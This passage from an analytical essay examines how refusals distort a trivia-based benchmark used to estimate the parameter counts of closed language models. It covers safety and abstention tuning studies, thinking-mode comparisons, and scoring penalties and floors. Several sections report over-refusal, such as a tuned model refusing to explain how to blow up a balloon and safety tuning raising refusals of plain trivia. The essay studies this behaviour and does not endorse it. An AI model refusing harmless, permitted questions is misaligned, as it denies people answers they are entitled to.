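In a further experiment, the researchers kept the tuning data at 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied the share of factual claims in the answers that the model knew. When it knew none of them, the tuned model refused to write 4 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it refused 13, and when it knew all of them, 214. The answers also differed somewhat in length, and the experiment used only one small model. Still, two developers could use the same refusal examples and produce models that refuse at very different rates, depending on the rest of their tuning data.

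Later stages of tuning can also add refusals. OLMo 3, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, has published versions from successive stages. The version tuned only on examples refused 9 of the 500 biographies. The version further trained on preferences between replies refused 200, and the version after a final stage of reinforcement learning refused 229. In this case the total number of true claims did not fall, because the biographies that the later versions did write contained more of them.

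### How safety tuning affects harmless questions

Safety tuning is meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. It usually trains the model on replies that open with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part of these replies makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. One of their tuned models refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

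They tuned four models that had received only pretraining, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and changed only the form of the safety replies. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

| Form of the safety replies | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
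|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal at the end | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 71%, but the model also answered a few more harmful requests. The most surprising row is "Thank you for asking!", an opening that contains no hint of refusal but did almost as much damage as the stock refusal. Kim and Kim conclude that any fixed opening encourages a model to link superficial features of a request to a set reply. A reason that mentions the requested action gives the model more to learn from.

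After tuning with stock refusals, a risky-sounding word in the question was the main influence on the reply for 48 of 79 harmless questions. After tuning with reasons only, the main influence was meaningful content for 78 of the 79.

Another experiment added the stock refusal only to examples containing one particular word. The version tuned with "shoot" answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%, while versions tuned with other words still answered 88–90% of them. The results for "money" are less clear. The version tuned with "money" answered 36% of harmless "money" questions, down from 60%, but the other four versions also fell to 42%. With 50 questions per word, that difference is only three questions.

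Factual items can also contain alarming words. A model might refuse to say who directed a film whose title begins with *Kill*, or when a weapons museum opened, because of the wording alone. Most of Li's items are about subjects like rivers, bridges, journals and computer scientists, so such refusals should affect only a small part of that test.

### What the two kinds of refusal share

Safety tuning could still make a model refuse more ordinary trivia questions if it strengthens a general tendency to refuse. This is plausible because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found overlap between knowledge and safety refusals. The paper's dataset contains 213 groups of four similar prompts. In each group, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, another asks for something sensitive, and the other two are answerable versions of these. For example,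 a group might ask how to find the phone number of an invented organisation and of a real but sensitive target.

For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers calculated the average difference in the model's internal numbers between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. Each average is a direction, and the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) reached between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models tested. The researchers then added either direction to a model's internal state while it read a prompt it would normally answer. This generally made the model refuse more often, strongly in one version of Llama and only slightly in Gemma. The parts that differed between the two directions affected the reasons the model gave for refusing, with one leading it to mention missing information more and the other safety.

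The 213 sets include only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, so they contain no borderline cases, such as facts that a model knows but is unsure of.

The same researchers also tuned three open-weight models in several ways. Knowledge tuning taught them to refuse questions they could not answer. Safety tuning used FalseReject, a set of examples designed to make models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The table shows the share of questions each version answered correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

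| Tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.1% | 45.3% | 68.2% |
| Knowledge only | 51.6% | 43.8% | 53.3% |
| Safety only | 48.5% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5% | 44.8% | 67.5% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% |
| Both mixed together | 37.9% | 40.3% | 42.7% |

Safety tuning alone reduced correct answers in all three models and raised refusals of plain trivia questions from 17% to 32% in Llama, 25% to 40% in Qwen and 12% to 42% in Gemma. The safety examples were meant to discourage unnecessary refusals, but they did so only on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where Llama's refusal rate fell from 26% to 12%. Knowledge tuning also affected these harmless questions, raising Llama's refusal rate on them from 26% to 60%.

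Knowledge tuning followed by safety tuning kept most of the correct answers, while the reverse order lost up to 25 percentage points. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that starting with safety tuning suppresses answers in general before knowledge tuning can teach the model to refuse selectively. Another possibility is that the last stage has the most influence, since FalseReject also teaches models to answer harmless questions. Neither explanation accounts for why mixing the two sets of examples worked about as badly as putting safety tuning first, or worse.

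### Refusal as a default

Research at Anthropic points to a more specific mechanism, in which the model refuses by default and recognising a name turns this off. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered questions. They found a group of features (patterns of internal activity with an identifiable role) that were active by default and led the model to say it could not answer. When a question mentioned a familiar person or thing, other features suppressed this group.

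The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

This mechanism can go wrong in two ways, because recognising a name is not the same as knowing the requested fact. If the name is familiar but the fact is missing, the default switches off and the model invents an answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. If the name is only faintly familiar, the default may stay on even though the parameters hold the fact, and the model refuses a question it could have answered. A likely case is a question about the founding year of a small town mentioned in a few documents, each of which gives the year.

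Li's results fit the first kind of error. For the most prominent subjects in the Wikidata items, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For the most obscure subjects, the two figures were close, at 30% and 26%. Wrong answers also made up 37–47% of replies about founding years, but under 1% of replies about capitals. Li's simpler explanation is that almost any four-digit number looks like a plausible year. The Haiku experiments cover one model, and nobody has shown how many of the refusals on Li's test come from a default of this kind.

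### Abstention or safety on a trivia test

Li attributes the refusals to safety tuning and calls the resulting loss a "silent tax". This explanation is probably too narrow for harmless trivia. A question about the mouth of a Russian river involves no danger. A question about an obscure museum is no more dangerous than one about a famous museum, but it is much more likely to leave a model uncertain. Low scores on such questions may therefore come from abstention training rather than safety tuning in the narrow sense of training against harmful requests.

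The TriviaQA results prevent a firmer conclusion, because safety tuning alone made three models refuse ordinary questions more often. Refusals of the questions about computer scientists are also ambiguous, because a model may refuse them for privacy reasons. Comparing refusals across tiers within one type of question would help. If refusals of founding-year questions rise steeply as the towns and museums become more obscure, the subject matter can't explain the rise, and uncertainty becomes the more likely cause.

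### How the question is worded

The prompt can also encourage refusal. Li's items about computer scientists include the instruction "If you don't know who this person is, say so." These items made up half of T5 and T7, and nearly a third of T6, before the 89 faulty items were removed. The instruction is a reasonable way to discourage models from inventing researchers, but it explicitly allows a cautious model to refuse in the tiers where it is least certain.

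Models respond very differently when a prompt permits them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model with little abstention training may answer anyway, while one with a lot may abstain whenever it has any doubt. The same permission can therefore lower one model's score and leave another's unchanged, even if both know the same number of researchers.

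The instruction also doesn't specify how sure the model should be before it answers. Someone who half remembers a name could reasonably answer or decline, depending on how bad a mistake would be. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by proposing "open rubric" tests, which state how wrong answers are penalised and check whether the model abstains more or less often as the penalty changes. Li's revised scoring has no penalty, so guessing can only help, but the items about computer scientists don't mention this and instead invite the model to refuse.

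## How far refusals lower the measured score

The clearest example in Li's results is the drop from 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models from Anthropic. On the calibration curve, those scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, so the 21.5-point drop in accuracy becomes a 22-fold difference in estimated size.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4

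Refusal rates for each model and tier would show how many of the lost points came from refusals, but the replies published by AIMS don't separate refusals from wrong answers. Li gives the share of correct and wrong answers in each tier, and subtracting both from 100% gives a rough estimate of the share of refusals. This estimate is an upper limit because it also includes the half point lost on each answer that earned half a point.

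| Tier | Sonnet 3.7: correct | wrong | refused, at most | Sonnet 4: correct | wrong | refused, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| T2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| T3 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| T4 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 56% | 5% | 39% |
| T5 | 77% | 8% | 15% | 15% | 1% | 84% |
| T6 | 37% | 19% | 44% | 2% | 3% | 95% |
| T7 | 11% | 22% | 67% | 2% | 6% | 92% |

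For T5, Li reports refusal rates of 15% and 85%, each within one percentage point of the rate found by subtraction. Tiers T4 to T6 account for about 18 of the 21.5 points. Sonnet 4 already refused some items in T3, where Sonnet 3.7 refused none and answered 97% correctly.

Sonnet 3.7 answered 77% of T5 items correctly and only 8% incorrectly, so the results by tier don't support Li's description of it as "bluffing instead" of refusing. The share of T5 items answered fell by 69 percentage points in the newer model, with correct answers falling by 62 points and wrong answers by 7. If Sonnet 3.7 had mostly been bluffing, the newer model's refusals would have removed errors and left the score almost unchanged.

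### Whether Sonnet 4 knows less

Li argues that if Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as Sonnet 3.7, most of the gap comes from refusals. That condition is plausible but unproven, as Li accepts. Sonnet 4 could be a smaller model, Anthropic could have trained it on different text, or later tuning could have made it worse at recalling obscure facts. A model trained to refuse when it lacks a fact would also refuse often, so a high refusal rate alone can't rule out any of these possibilities.

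When a model loses knowledge but stays equally willing to answer, wrong answers replace correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2% on the test, and the later GPT-4o-mini scored 55.4%. Both answered 73% of the T5 items, but correct answers fell from 48% to 25% and wrong ones rose from 25% to 48%. Li thinks the newer model may be smaller. Between the two Sonnets, correct and wrong answers both fell, so Sonnet 4 must have become less willing to answer, though it may also know less.

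The later Sonnet models' results make a large loss of knowledge less likely. Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.8% and refused at most 69% of the T5 items, Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.0% and refused at most 15%, and Sonnet 5 scored 68.2% and refused at most 22%. If the scores reflected size alone, Anthropic would have cut Sonnet from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion and then, two releases later, increased it to about 770 billion. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic changed how readily the models refuse and later largely reversed the change.

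Nikolić's lower bound of 405 billion parameters for Sonnet 4 supports the same conclusion. On Li's curve, a model of that size would be expected to score about 66%, 15 points more than Sonnet 4 did. If the bound is right, a difference in size could explain only about a third of the gap between the two Sonnets, although models of equal size often differ by several points. The bound doesn't rule out different training data or facts lost in tuning as causes of the gap.

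Li also compared which T5 and T6 items the two models got right. The overlap was 1.72 times what chance would produce. Since Sonnet 3.7 answered about 57% of these items correctly, it must have answered almost every item correctly that Sonnet 4 did. This could happen if Sonnet 4 had the same knowledge but was more cautious, or if it was a smaller model that knew only the more common facts. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of a common origin, but only four of these items drew wrong answers from both models.

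### The same model with and without thinking mode

Comparing one model with thinking mode on and off avoids most of these problems. Thinking mode adds written reasoning but leaves the parameters unchanged, so a difference between the two scores can't come from size, training data or facts lost in tuning.

Li tested 30 models in both settings. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Thinking mode | Accuracy | T5 correct | T5 wrong | T5 refused, at most | Size from the curve |
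|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Off | 56.1% | 25% | 1% | 74% | 101 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | On | 70.7% | 71% | 6% | 23% | 847 billion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 72.6% | 77% | 8% | 15% | 1.1 trillion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 61.6% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 225 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 51.1% | 15% | 1% | 84% | 49 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 57.4% | 34% | 2% | 64% | 122 billion |
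| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 60.1% | 34% | 2% | 64% | 181 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 77.3% | 84% | 12% | 4% | 2.2 trillion |
| Grok-4.20 | Off | 69.3% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 689 billion |
| Grok-4.20 | On | 66.5% | 61% | 13% | 26% | 457 billion |

Thinking mode raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 14.6 points and its estimated size more than eightfold. On T5, the model answered about 51 more items in every hundred with thinking on, and about 46 of those extra answers were correct. Reasoning can't supply facts that the parameters lack, so Opus 4.1 must store many facts that its score without thinking doesn't reflect.

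DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best check on the size estimates because its parameter count is public, at 1.6 trillion. The curve gives 2.2 trillion with thinking mode, which is 1.4 times the actual count, and 181 billion without it, which is about a ninth of the actual count.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 11 points in thinking mode, and its estimated size fell to about a fifth. The model refused more often, and its wrong answers fell from 19% to 4% on T6 and from 22% to 8% on T7. If reasoning had made it recall facts less accurately, wrong answers should have become more common. The evidence for withheld knowledge is unusually direct here, because the same model gave the missing answers when thinking mode was off.

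With thinking mode on, the gap between the two Sonnets also shrank from 21.5 points to 4.2, with Sonnet 3.7 at 61.6% and Sonnet 4 at 57.4%. The difference in their estimated sizes fell from 22-fold to less than twofold. Much of the narrowing comes from Sonnet 3.7's extra refusals, so it doesn't prove that the two models know equally much. Sonnet 4 gained only 6.3 points and still refused up to 64% of the T5 items.

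### Better recall or fewer refusals

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking mode can help a model recall stored facts. It can also make the model more willing to answer. Opus 4.1 may have refused some items because it had stored the answer but couldn't recall it without reasoning first. If so, forcing it to answer without reasoning would have produced mistakes, and its refusals weren't withholding answers it could have given.

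Grok-4.20, a model from xAI, shows both effects. Without thinking mode, it refused no questions. With thinking mode on, correct answers rose from 91% to 97% on T3 and from 76% to 83% on T4, mostly because wrong answers became correct. On T6, correct answers fell from 31% to 19% while refusals rose to as much as 61%. The model's total score barely changed because the gains in the middle tiers partly offset the losses in the harder ones.

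Models that rarely refuse show how much thinking mode helps with recall alone, since a large benefit would turn many of their wrong answers into correct ones. Eleven of the 30 models refused at most about 10% of the T5 items without thinking mode. With it, their accuracy changed by −2.8 to +1.1 points, with an average of −0.5. Nine other models refused more than half of the items, and all nine scored higher with thinking mode, by 7.4 points on average and by as much as 17.3.

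This pattern suggests that most of the large gains came from models answering questions they had refused. It isn't conclusive, because models with low scores have more room to improve, and some of the eleven may reason a little in both settings. Li also ran each test only once, so changes of about a point could be noise.

Li instead interprets the results as evidence that thinking mode helps models retrieve facts. Averaged over all 30 models, the benefit was largest in T3 and T4 and disappeared in T7. But the models with the biggest gains improved most in T5, where Opus 4.1 rose by 46 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 50. Both models had mostly refused the T5 items.

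If a model refuses questions both with and without thinking mode, comparing its two scores shows little about whether it knows the answers. GPT-5 mini refused up to 73% of the T5 items without thinking mode and up to 68% with it. Its total score rose by less than a point with thinking mode, but that small change is not evidence that it lacked the facts.

### Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8

Anthropic's Opus models show a similar decline over several releases. The figures below are for the models without thinking mode.

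| Model | Accuracy | T5 correct | T5 refused, at most | T6 correct | T6 refused, at most | Size from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 72% | 19% | 29% | 55% | 892 billion |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 77% | 16% | 33% | 38% | 1.3 trillion |
| Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 59% | 36% | 20% | 70% | 538 billion |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 41% | 55% | 13% | 80% | 236 billion |

The curve, read literally, would mean that Opus 4.8 is one-fifth the size of Opus 4.6. Li attributes the lower estimate to refusals, and the results by tier fit that explanation. Wrong answers on T6 fell from 29% to 7%. When Opus 4.8 answered a T6 item, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 53% for Opus 4.6. A model that had become more cautious would drop its least certain answers first, so its remaining answers would be more accurate. Opus could also have lost some knowledge.

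Another of Li's tests, which compares these models' mistakes on T5 and T6, weakens the assumption that they share the same knowledge. Versions of one model often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while independently trained models almost never do. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave different answers on all 15 items that both got wrong. Li takes this as a sign that Opus 4.7 came from a new training run, in which case it could have learned different facts.

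But later tuning can also change a model's mistakes. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B is a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Their correct answers overlap heavily, but of the 12 items both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to only one. The absence of shared mistakes therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was trained from scratch, especially with so few items to compare.

The estimates for these models also depend on how the test scores mistakes and refusals. Sturb and LawrenceC quote an estimate of 5.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 from the first version of Li's paper, about four times the current estimate.

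### Open-weight models of known size

A large open-weight model that often refuses can score about the same as Sonnet 4. Hermes 4 405B, a tuned version of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, scored 52.2% in Li's results, compared with 51.1% for Sonnet 4. On T5, both models answered 15% of the items correctly, while Hermes 4 answered 2% wrongly and Sonnet 4 answered 1% wrongly. The size estimate from the curve for Hermes 4 is about 58 billion parameters, a seventh of its true size.

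Its predecessor, Hermes 3 405B, scored 45.6%, which corresponds to only 22 billion parameters. It refused up to 93% of the T5 items and gave almost no wrong answers. A model that scores near 50% can therefore be several times larger than the curve suggests. Li doesn't report a score for the original Llama 3.1 405B, so the results can't show how much of the shortfall comes from refusals and how much from facts the Hermes models lost in tuning.

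A high refusal rate doesn't always make the estimate too low. Llama 3.3 70B refused up to 61% of the T5 items, yet the curve puts it at 113 billion parameters, well above its true 71 billion. A model of that size probably couldn't answer most T5 items correctly anyway, so refusing lowers its score only a little. A larger model loses more points for the same number of refusals because it could have answered more of the refused items correctly. The calibration curve also includes many models that sometimes refuse, so an estimate becomes too low when a model refuses more questions it could answer than is usual for its size.

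Llama 4 Scout is a weaker example of refusals lowering a score than Li suggests. The model has 109 billion parameters. Li's text gives its estimated size from the score as 18 billion, but the 48.8% score in the full results corresponds to 35 billion. The 18 billion figure may come from an earlier version of the scoring.

Scout also gave many wrong answers. On T3, it answered 75% correctly and 25% wrongly, and refused none. On T4, it answered 45% correctly and 44% wrongly. Refusals became common only in the harder tiers, reaching at most 35% on T5 and 61% on T7.

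A model of Scout's true size should score about 57%, roughly eight points higher than Scout did. If Scout had answered its refused items as accurately as the items it did answer in the same tier, it would have gained about four points, and its estimated size would have risen to about 60 billion parameters. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because models tend to refuse the items on which their confidence is lowest. Refusals therefore explain perhaps half of the shortfall, and wrong answers explain the rest.

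Results for Llama 4 Maverick, Scout's larger relative, support this reading. Maverick also refused up to 35% of the T5 items, but its wrong-answer rate was 14%, compared with 43% for Scout. Maverick's estimated size from the curve is 333 billion parameters, not far from its true 402 billion.

### Differences between developers

The table shows the share of each model's missed items that it answered wrongly instead of refusing, calculated from Li's results for T5 to T7. Where Li tested a model both with and without thinking mode, the table uses the results without it.

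| Model | Developer | Total accuracy | Share of missed items answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | xAI | 69.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 77.2% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 79.5% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 82.6% | 91% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 73.7% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 75.8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 73.5% | 36% |
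| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 60.1% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 51.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 55.5% | 4% |

This share varies widely within a single company, although Li calls it a "vendor fingerprint". Anthropic's models range from 4% to 45% in this table. Thinking mode also changes the share, lowering Grok-4.20's from 100% to about 21% and raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 10% to 63%. Li's average of 11% for Claude models appears to give wrong answers as a share of all items. As a share of missed items, the average across the Claude results is about 18%.

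Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy by OpenAI, a competitor. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers when they couldn't use tools such as web browsing. The questions differed from Li's, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI also found that the Claude models' accuracy was still low on the questions they answered. Sonnet 4 did much better on Li's T5 items, where about 15 of every 16 answers were correct. A tester therefore can't assume that a model would have answered most of the refused questions correctly, because the share probably depends on the questions as well as the model.

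These differences make close rankings unreliable. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, but it refused at most 1% of the T6 items, while GPT-5 refused up to 30%. GPT-5 would overtake GPT-4.1 in total accuracy if it answered about a third of those refused items correctly, even with no gain in the other tiers.

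## How the scoring of refusals changes the estimate

Any score for a test with refused items rests on an assumption about how many of those items the model knows. Let c be the share of items that a model answers correctly and r the share that it refuses. If it knows a fraction x of the refused items, then, lucky guesses aside, the share of all items that it knows is

c + x·r.

The graded replies give c and r but say nothing about x, so whoever picks the scoring rule also picks a value for x.

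### What the common scores assume

If a model answers a share c of all questions correctly, refuses a share r, and knows the answers to a share x of those it refuses, then the share it knows overall is c + xr. Using accuracy, c, as the estimate assumes that x is 0, meaning the model knows none of the refused questions. Dividing correct answers by attempted ones gives c/(1 − r), which is right only if the model knows refused questions as often as answered ones. Counting every refused question as known gives c + r. Since x is between 0 and 1, the true share is between c and c + r.

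On T5, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 15% of the questions correctly and 1% wrongly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% correctly and 8% wrongly. Which model appears to know more depends on what we assume about the questions each model left unanswered.

| Assumption about refused items | Score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | c | 15% | 77% |
| Known as often as answered items | c/(1 − r) | 94% | 91% |
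| All known | c + r | 99% | 92% |

Sonnet 4 may know from 15% to 99% of these facts, and Sonnet 3.7 from 77% to 92%. The graded replies don't show which model knows more, because Sonnet 3.7's range lies entirely inside Sonnet 4's. Sonnet 4 would have to know about 74% of the items it refused to reach Sonnet 3.7's minimum of 77%. That is a lot, but the grades don't rule it out. All these figures are slightly imprecise because some answers about computer scientists received half points.

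The same calculation works for the whole test. The table below uses Li's results for each tier and converts each score to a size with the calibration curve. Sizes above about 2 trillion parameters only re-express the scores on another scale, because the curve has no data from open-weight models that large.

| Model | None known | Known as often as answered items in the same tier | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
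| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% (2.2 trillion) | 77% (2.2 trillion) | 78% (2.3 trillion) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% (4.7 trillion) | 83% (5.0 trillion) | 84% (5.8 trillion) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6% (1.1 trillion) | 82% (4.6 trillion) | 91% (16 trillion) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% (538 billion) | 84% (5.4 trillion) | 95% (28 trillion) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% (49 billion) | 79% (2.6 trillion) | 98% (42 trillion) |

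The assumption about refusals makes almost no difference for GPT-4.1, which hardly ever refuses. For Sonnet 4, the highest size estimate is 42 trillion parameters, more than 800 times the lowest. That size is implausible, but ruling it out requires information beyond the grades.

A model is probably no more likely to know an item it refuses than one it answers in the same tier. Under this mild assumption, the middle column can replace the last one as the upper limit, which narrows the range. For Sonnet 4, the upper limit is still about 50 times the lower one. The middle column treats each tier separately, which matters because Sonnet 4 answered 96% of its attempted items correctly over the whole test mainly by attempting the easy ones. On T6 it attempted only about ten items and got fewer than half of them right.

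### When a model guesses correctly

Even c isn't a strict lower limit, because some correct answers are lucky. If a model knows a share k of the items and guesses the rest with a success rate g, its accuracy is

c = k + g(1 − k).

A model that scores 40% without refusing anything, and whose guesses succeed 10% of the time, therefore knows only a third of the facts.

For founding years, g is only 1 in 500, because a blind guess has to pick from 500 plausible years. The items about computer scientists are easier to guess, because an answer that gives only the right subfield earns half a point. Of the 345 researchers that Li originally included, 62 work in computer security, so a program that always replied "computer security" would earn about 9% of the available points on these items.

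This probably helps to explain a strange result in T7, the most obscure tier. SmolLM2-360M, with 362 million parameters, scored 18% there, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 6% without thinking mode. The small model is very unlikely to know more obscure facts than one over 4,000 times its size. Li accepts that lucky or partly informed guesses account for some of the T7 scores. A model that refuses gets none of these points, so comparing two models by accuracy favours the one that guesses, even when both know the same facts.

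### A penalty for wrong answers

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each wrong answer. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 facts. The first answers every question and gets 40 wrong. The second answers 40 correctly and refuses the other 60, including 20 it knows. Their average scores are as follows.

| Penalty λ | Model that answers everything | Model that refuses 60 items |
|---|---|---|
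| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two models, although both know the same number of facts. The refusing model made no mistakes, so its score stays the same, and it ranks higher only because the other model's score falls.

In a size estimate, this fall works as hidden credit for refusals. Imagine a calibration curve fitted only to models that answer everything. A model of this kind with accuracy a gets a share 1 − a wrong and scores a + λ(1 − a). A refusing model gets a share 1 − c − r wrong and scores c + λ(1 − c − r). Setting the two scores equal and solving for a gives

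a = c + r × |λ| / (1 + |λ|).

The curve therefore gives the refusing model the same size as a model that answers everything and knows c plus a fixed fraction of r. That fraction, the x from the start of this section, is 0 for λ = 0, a third for λ = −0.5, a half for λ = −1 and two thirds for λ = −2. In the example, λ = −0.5 gives the two models the same size because the refusing model happened to know exactly a third of its refused items. To choose the right λ, a tester would already need to know what fraction of the refused items the model knew.

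The same fraction is the confidence a model needs before answering has a higher expected score than refusing. A perfectly calibrated model tuned with λ = −1 would therefore know fewer than half of the items it refuses, and scoring it with λ = −1 would give it too much credit for them. An underconfident model might know most of the items it refuses, and would get too little credit.

### Size estimates under different penalties

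Li recalculated the accuracy of the same 93 open-weight models under five penalties, refitted the curve each time and used it to estimate the size of several closed models. All the rows with a penalty also use a floor, which raises negative tier scores to zero.

| Penalty λ | R² of the curve | 90% interval, factor either way | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 3.20 | 538 billion | 2.2 trillion |
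| −0.25 | 0.936 | 2.64 | 761 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | 0.935 | 2.65 | 916 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| −1 | 0.934 | 2.68 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| −2 | 0.920 | 2.99 | 1.5 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times the size of Opus 4.7. At λ = −1 the two size estimates are equal, and at λ = −2 the estimate for Opus 4.7 is slightly larger. The replies are the same in every row, and the R² of the curve varies by at most 0.03.

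In the tier results, changing λ from 0 to −2 lowers GPT-4.1's score by about 18 points, because it gives wrong answers when it doesn't know. Opus 4.7 refuses most of those items, so its score falls by only about 7. The curve drops by about 14 points, since most open-weight models also give many wrong answers. This is why Opus 4.7 rises relative to the curve and GPT-4.1 falls.

The real curve gives less credit for refusals than the earlier formula because the open-weight models it is based on also refuse some items. At λ = −1, the estimate for Opus 4.7 equals the estimate that the curve without a penalty would give for an accuracy of about 73%. This is equivalent to counting about a fifth of its refused items as known, whereas the formula would count half.

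A penalty doesn't remove the apparent decline of the Opus models either. At λ = −1, the tier results still imply roughly 1.7 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 0.6 trillion for Opus 4.8. The gap shrinks from more than fivefold to just under threefold, but the order stays the same, although Li writes that it "largely reverts" under a mild penalty.

### The floor

The floor has a larger effect than the size of the penalty. GPT-4.1 answered 47% of the T6 items correctly and 52% wrongly. At λ = −1 its T6 score is about −0.05, which the floor raises to 0, the same score as a model that knew none of these facts. Opus 4.7 answered 20% correctly and 10% wrongly, so it scores 0.10 and ranks above GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 gave more than twice as many correct answers.

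Small models that guess gain the most from the floor. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, answered about 90% of the T4, T5 and T6 items wrongly. At λ = −1, its total score is about −0.31 without the floor and 0.22 with it. The floor raises GPT-5.5's score only from 0.66 to 0.74. Because small models gain so much more than large ones, the curve flattens from 29.5 points for each tenfold increase in size to 16.5. The same lead in points over a typical open-weight model then implies a much larger difference in size.

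| Penalty λ | R² with floor | R² without floor | GPT-5.5 with floor | GPT-5.5 without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.25 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 4.1 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| −0.5 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 4.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | 0.934 | 0.830 | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | 0.920 | 0.723 | 4.4 trillion | 0.97 trillion |

The penalty has little effect on the fit only when the floor is applied. Without the floor, a heavy penalty makes the fit much worse, and at λ = −2 the 90% interval extends by a factor of 9.9 in either direction. With no penalty, the floor has no effect because no tier score can be negative.

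This table explains most of the gap between the first version's estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and the 1.5 trillion that Sturb and LawrenceC obtained. The first version used λ = −1. The paper described the tier scores as unfloored, but its code applied a floor. Sturb and LawrenceC found the mismatch when they ran the code, and removed both the floor and 131 items they considered ambiguous or wrong. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7.

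Li replied with results for twelve combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. Switching off the floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without thinking mode from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion, so the faulty items accounted for only a small part of the correction. Li conceded that a range would have been more honest than a single number, and said that the original settings had the highest R² on the open-weight models.

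A reader on LessWrong questioned whether removing the floor was a correction, because any scoring formula is a convention and the floored one predicted the known model sizes better. This is a fair objection to treating 1.5 trillion as the true figure, but it doesn't support the 9.7 trillion estimate. A better fit among open-weight models is no evidence that the floored formula suits a closed model that behaves differently.

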